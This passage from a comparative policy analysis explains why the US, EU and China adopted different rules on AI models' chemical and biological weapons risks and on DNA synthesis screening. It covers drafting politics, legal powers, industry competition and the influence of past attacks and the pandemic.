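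The law firm Gilbert + Tobin dates the demotion of fundamental rights to the third draft instead. Campaigners protested against that draft, which may be why many accounts start there. Torchio and Goodger's draft-by-draft history is more detailed and probably right.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the recital that mentions CBRN also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, so the drafters had picked some risks from a single paragraph and left others optional. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from a group of organisations to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, makes the same complaint about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual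 intimate images.

According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the drafters reasoned that other companies build many different products on a general-purpose model, often without the developer's knowledge, so those companies should be responsible when a product violates someone's rights. An employer that uses a chatbot to reject older applicants knows much more about that decision than the chatbot's developer does.

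Weapons differ because someone asking for help with a pathogen may use the developer's own chatbot, with no other company in between, and the developer can test the model and filter its answers. The drafters make a standard product-safety argument that the company best placed to prevent a harm should have the duty to prevent it. On this reading, the Code names CBRN because the Act began as a product law, and the Act's commitment to rights had little influence.

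Industry pressure is another possible reason. Torchio and Goodger report that companies, especially foreign ones, strongly opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign. The US administration also tried to influence the text, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. The leading American developers were already testing their models for help with weapons, so a duty to continue would cost them little, whereas a duty to look for every kind of discrimination could have been expensive and open-ended. This explanation is an inference from the companies' interests, and no drafter appears to have confirmed it.

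The final Code of July 2025 is a compromise, which Gilbert + Tobin describe as splitting the difference. Torchio and Goodger welcome it because the drafters removed the two tiers and now require companies to check whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic. In practice a ranking remains, because every signatory must assess CBRN risks but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights.

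When the EU revised the AI Act in 2026, the Parliament and the member states' governments restored part of what the drafters had made optional by adding a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. European legislators still seem to care a great deal about values, but the experts who wrote the weapons rules were solving a narrower problem.

### What does each government have the power to do?

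Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU can make a law only if the treaties give it a suitable power, so it has to approach weapons through some other subject. Its rules on chemical and biological dangers come from at least six policy areas:

| EU law | Main power behind it |
|---|---|
| **AI Act, 2024** | Internal market |
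| **Proposed Biotech Act, 2025** | Internal market, public health and support for industry |
| **Terrorism directive, 2017** | Cooperation on serious cross-border crime |
| **Export control regulation, 2021** | Common trade policy |
| **Directive on biological agents at work, 2000** | Protection of workers |
| **Directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, 2009** | Protection of the environment |

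These different powers help explain why the laboratory directives focus on accidents and why the AI Act applies when a company puts a model on the market. Chun and colleagues report that negotiators also made clear in the final round of talks that the Act does not infringe on member states' security powers or cover military uses.

The documents support this explanation well. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) justifies DNA screening by citing "divergent or absent national rules", which raise companies' costs, put some at a disadvantage and make it harder to prevent misuse. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, because it considered a uniform rule necessary for biosecurity.

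However, the memorandum is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because the Commission has to argue that different national rules hinder trade in order to use its internal market power. It would have made this argument whatever its reasons were. The Commission also writes that biotechnology is becoming more accessible and therefore easier to misuse. During the consultation, universities and non-profits complained that voluntary screening led to inconsistent compliance. The Commission probably wanted both a uniform market and better security, and the treaties gave it a reason to emphasise the market.

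The EU was able to make companies assess weapons risks even though it lacks authority over national security, but it had to write those duties as conditions for selling a product. Legal power therefore explains the form of the European rules better than it explains why they exist.

American presidents have almost the opposite problem. They can order federal agencies to act on national security within days and attach conditions to research grants, but only Congress can create a general duty for private companies. Mehta and Hopkins note that Congress has been passing unusually few laws, and that disputes over which committee is in charge can hold up even bipartisan bills. This should produce rules that appear quickly, don't cover private companies and change with the president. Biden's AI order fits that pattern, since it lasted less than 15 months and relied on a 1950 law for its one duty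 on companies. The DNA screening policy binds only people who take federal money, as expected, but the White House took 18 months to produce it.

The powers of the presidency explain why federal rules are unstable, but not which way they will change. Trump could have kept Biden's order instead of revoking it. These powers also don't explain the state laws, which exist because American states can legislate on public safety without federal permission. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and it advised Congress against creating a new federal AI regulator. If Congress followed both recommendations, developers could be freed from the state duties without taking on comparable federal ones.

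China's government faces no comparable legal obstacle, and officials could have added a weapons test to the filing system at any time. One reason they haven't may be that responsibility is split between departments. In the second part of the University of Turku essay, Sun notes that China's reliance on several departments can cause administrative friction. Different departments handle weapons, pathogens, exports and chatbots, so perhaps none of them considers itself responsible for the weapons information a chatbot could provide. This explanation is a guess, as no official has given it as the reason.

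### Does it matter where the companies and experts are?

Most companies that develop the most capable models are American. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A government can more easily inspect a laboratory in its own territory, and has more reason to feel responsible for what that laboratory produces. This helps explain why California acted before other states, and why federal testers have good access to new models.

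But the rules in the EU and China are the opposite of what the location of leading developers would suggest. The EU has few leading developers but the strictest binding duties, which it can impose because it sets the conditions for companies that want European customers. Chun and colleagues write that the AI Act is widely seen as an attempt to make the EU the leading AI rule-maker, helped by the Brussels effect, in which foreign companies follow European rules to keep access to the market. China has many leading developers but no binding duty to test for weapons risks.

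Access to expertise might explain the differences better than location does. Convergence Analysis argues that laws on AI and CBRN weapons require unusually deep technical knowledge, and that regulators can't design good tests without specialists in both AI and weapons. Some of that knowledge is classified. The United States has a lot of this knowledge in its national laboratories, so Biden could ask the Department of Energy to build tests for AI models.

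China and several EU countries, including Germany, Finland and the Netherlands, also have people who understand nerve agents very well, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples to approved laboratories there. The EU's difficulty is that its experts work for national governments, often for the armed forces, while the Commission supervises the AI models. This division again results from the EU treaties.

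Britain shows that a government can do serious testing even when most of the companies are foreign, as long as it pays for experts and the companies cooperate. No European or Chinese official appears to have cited a lack of classified knowledge as a reason for weaker rules, so the case for location is almost entirely inferred. Location explains the quality of government testing reasonably well, but it hardly explains why binding rules exist.

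### The fear of falling behind

Competition is the best-documented explanation, because politicians often talk about it. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another order that described some existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". Vice-President JD Vance said soon afterwards that "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Siddiqui and colleagues quote as an example of the new administration's tone. One aim of the White House framework of March 2026 is "ensuring American AI dominance".

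European officials have similar worries. In the Biotech Act memorandum, the Commission complains that investors put about €219 billion of venture capital into American health biotechnology between 2015 and June 2025, compared with €25 billion in the EU. It also reports that 66 of the 67 European biotechnology companies that went public over six years listed outside the EU. In July 2025, 46 large European companies asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, but a Commission spokesperson replied that there was no pause.

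China has economic reasons for putting development first. Sheehan and Singer write that prices are falling, the population is ageing, and the government hopes AI will help with both. The government prefers technical standards to new laws partly because experts and companies can revise standards quickly, without heavily burdening the industry.

Competition explains only part of what governments did, because they loosened some rules on AI and biotechnology while keeping or tightening others. Trump ended the reporting duty, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. But the EU kept the duties for the most capable models on schedule, although the AI Office promised signatories of the Code a more lenient first year. Trump also ordered stricter DNA screening in May 2025, and the White House issued the new policy in November 2026. The Commission proposed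 its own screening duty in a law meant to make European biotechnology more competitive.

The reason may be that screening costs the important companies little and could even help them. For a European DNA supplier, one EU rule is cheaper to follow than many national ones. Mehta and Hopkins point out that nearly all the firms that sell screening services are American. They argue that strict rules at home could help those firms win customers abroad, as American drug regulation did for companies that test medicines. AI developers, by contrast, mostly saw the early proposals for binding AI rules as a cost. Competition seems to weaken only the rules that large companies dislike, so it explains some of the missing duties but not the general pattern.

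### Do older laws make new ones unnecessary?

A government might choose not to regulate AI because it already has strong laws on weapons, pathogens and chemicals. The United States, the European Union and China could all make this argument, since each bans chemical and biological weapons and regulates laboratories. If they had acted on this reasoning, the jurisdiction with the strictest older laws should have been the slowest to regulate AI.

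The United States had criminal penalties for unregistered pathogens long before it became the first of the three to impose an AI duty covering chemical and biological risks. Chun and colleagues observe that Biden's order mostly added to the work of existing agencies and the laws they enforce. Older law seems to have made new rules easier to write in this case, because officials already had definitions, lists and staff to work with.

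The evidence on DNA screening is more direct. Zakaria and colleagues find that countries without a screening rule have often never considered the question, and that active opposition is not the usual reason. This finding applies particularly to poorer countries, but it is still a reason not to assume that a government without a rule has decided its pathogen laws are good enough.

Chemical weapons support this explanation best. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers new poisons and has inspectors, so legislators may see few gaps to fill. None of the three jurisdictions requires manufacturers to screen orders for new toxic compounds, and the American executive order asked companies to report tests for biological weapons but not chemical ones. But officials have not said that they left chemicals out because of the convention. The weaker evidence that AI helps with chemical weapons would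 also explain the omission.

### Attacks, accidents and a pandemic

People who worry about chemical and biological terrorism usually mention two cases. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

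In response to the anthrax letters, Congress within a year made it a crime to possess biological agents without a peaceful reason, and extended the select agent programme from laboratories that transferred dangerous pathogens to everyone who held them. The attacks plausibly also left a network of officials and researchers who were ready to worry about AI in 2023, but this is an inference, and many other things happened in the more than 20 years between the letters and Biden's order.

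Japan is a counterexample. It suffered the worst chemical terrorism of any rich country, yet its 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and contains no penalties. An attack can lead to strict laws on the materials involved without making a country quicker to regulate AI.

Smaller scares and the pandemic explain the DNA rules better. Epstein and colleagues call the history of American screening "a progression of reactive steps" after the poliovirus synthesis of 2002. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. They explain the jump with the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. COVID-19 made people take biological danger seriously, companies had already tested screening methods, and American intelligence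 agencies had begun to say openly that some countries have offensive biological weapons programmes.

This also helps explain why Trump dropped Biden's AI order but called for tighter DNA rules. Neither national security nor competition alone accounts for the difference, since the first was a reason to keep both and the second a reason to weaken both. In his May 2025 order on biological research, Trump criticised the Biden administration for allowing risky experiments on pathogens and for funding such research in China. Many of his supporters believe that a laboratory in Wuhan caused the pandemic. Stricter biology rules fitted that belief, while stricter AI rules were part of Biden's programme and threatened an industry Trump favoured.

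The pandemic affected Chinese law too. In February 2020 Xi Jinping called for biosecurity to become part of the national security system, and the Biosecurity Law followed that October. Xi's statement is good documentary evidence of motive, but the law deals with disease, laboratories and genetic resources. That concern about biology did not extend to DNA orders or chatbots. On AI, Sheehan and Singer think the party fears losing control over information, the technology's social effects and AI systems themselves.

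Mehta and Hopkins offer another reason why China has no screening rule. They argue that screening spreads through informal contacts between officials, and that China and India have weaker links with Washington than New Zealand, which proposed a screening law despite its small market. Their argument fits the countries they list, but they don't show that any Chinese official had considered screening and lacked advice. Chinese companies already follow an international screening standard, so the idea is already known there.

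The European Commission's memorandum cites the growing accessibility of biotechnology as the danger and does not mention a particular attack. Between 42% and 52% of respondents to its public consultation agreed that biosecurity threats, including misuse, were a main challenge in security and defence. Similar shares said the same of three other challenges, including Europe's dependence on foreign manufacturing. These answers are consistent with a modest, general concern, and the EU has moved at about the pace one would expect from such a concern.

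### Which explanation fits which gap?

Competition best explains why the United States no longer has a federal duty to report biological tests. The administration wanted to remove obstacles for AI companies, and Trump could end the duty without Congress because it came from an executive order. A statute would probably have lasted longer, since in 2025 he would have needed Congress to repeal it. Competition doesn't explain why China lacks a rule on DNA orders. The most likely reason is that regulators have not made the issue a priority, although the evidence for this is thin.

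A regulator's purpose best explains why some rules, such as those in China's frameworks, bind no one. China has the legal power to make weapons testing compulsory, a filing system that could include it, and experts who take the danger seriously, but it has no regulator whose main job is to prevent weapons misuse. The Cyberspace Administration made the frameworks' advice on labelling binding within about a year, and labelling is close to its usual work of controlling what people see online. This explanation would look much weaker if the agency added weapons to the filing tests without first receiving a broader mandate.

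Specialised biology and chemistry models escape binding rules in all three jurisdictions, so differences between the jurisdictions cannot fully explain this gap. Legislators in all three were reacting to chatbots. Chun and colleagues report that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was a compromise between proposals from the Parliament and the Commission, one ten times lower and the other ten times higher. The two bodies were negotiating how many large general-purpose models to regulate, not whether to regulate small models of proteins or toxins.

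When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Biden's order was the one exception. It was written with the question of who might make a weapon in mind, and it set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. It was the only rule of the period that clearly covered a large protein model. Purpose therefore also explains why the other rules did not clearly cover such models, but the United States now shares this gap with the European Union and China because the order has been revoked.
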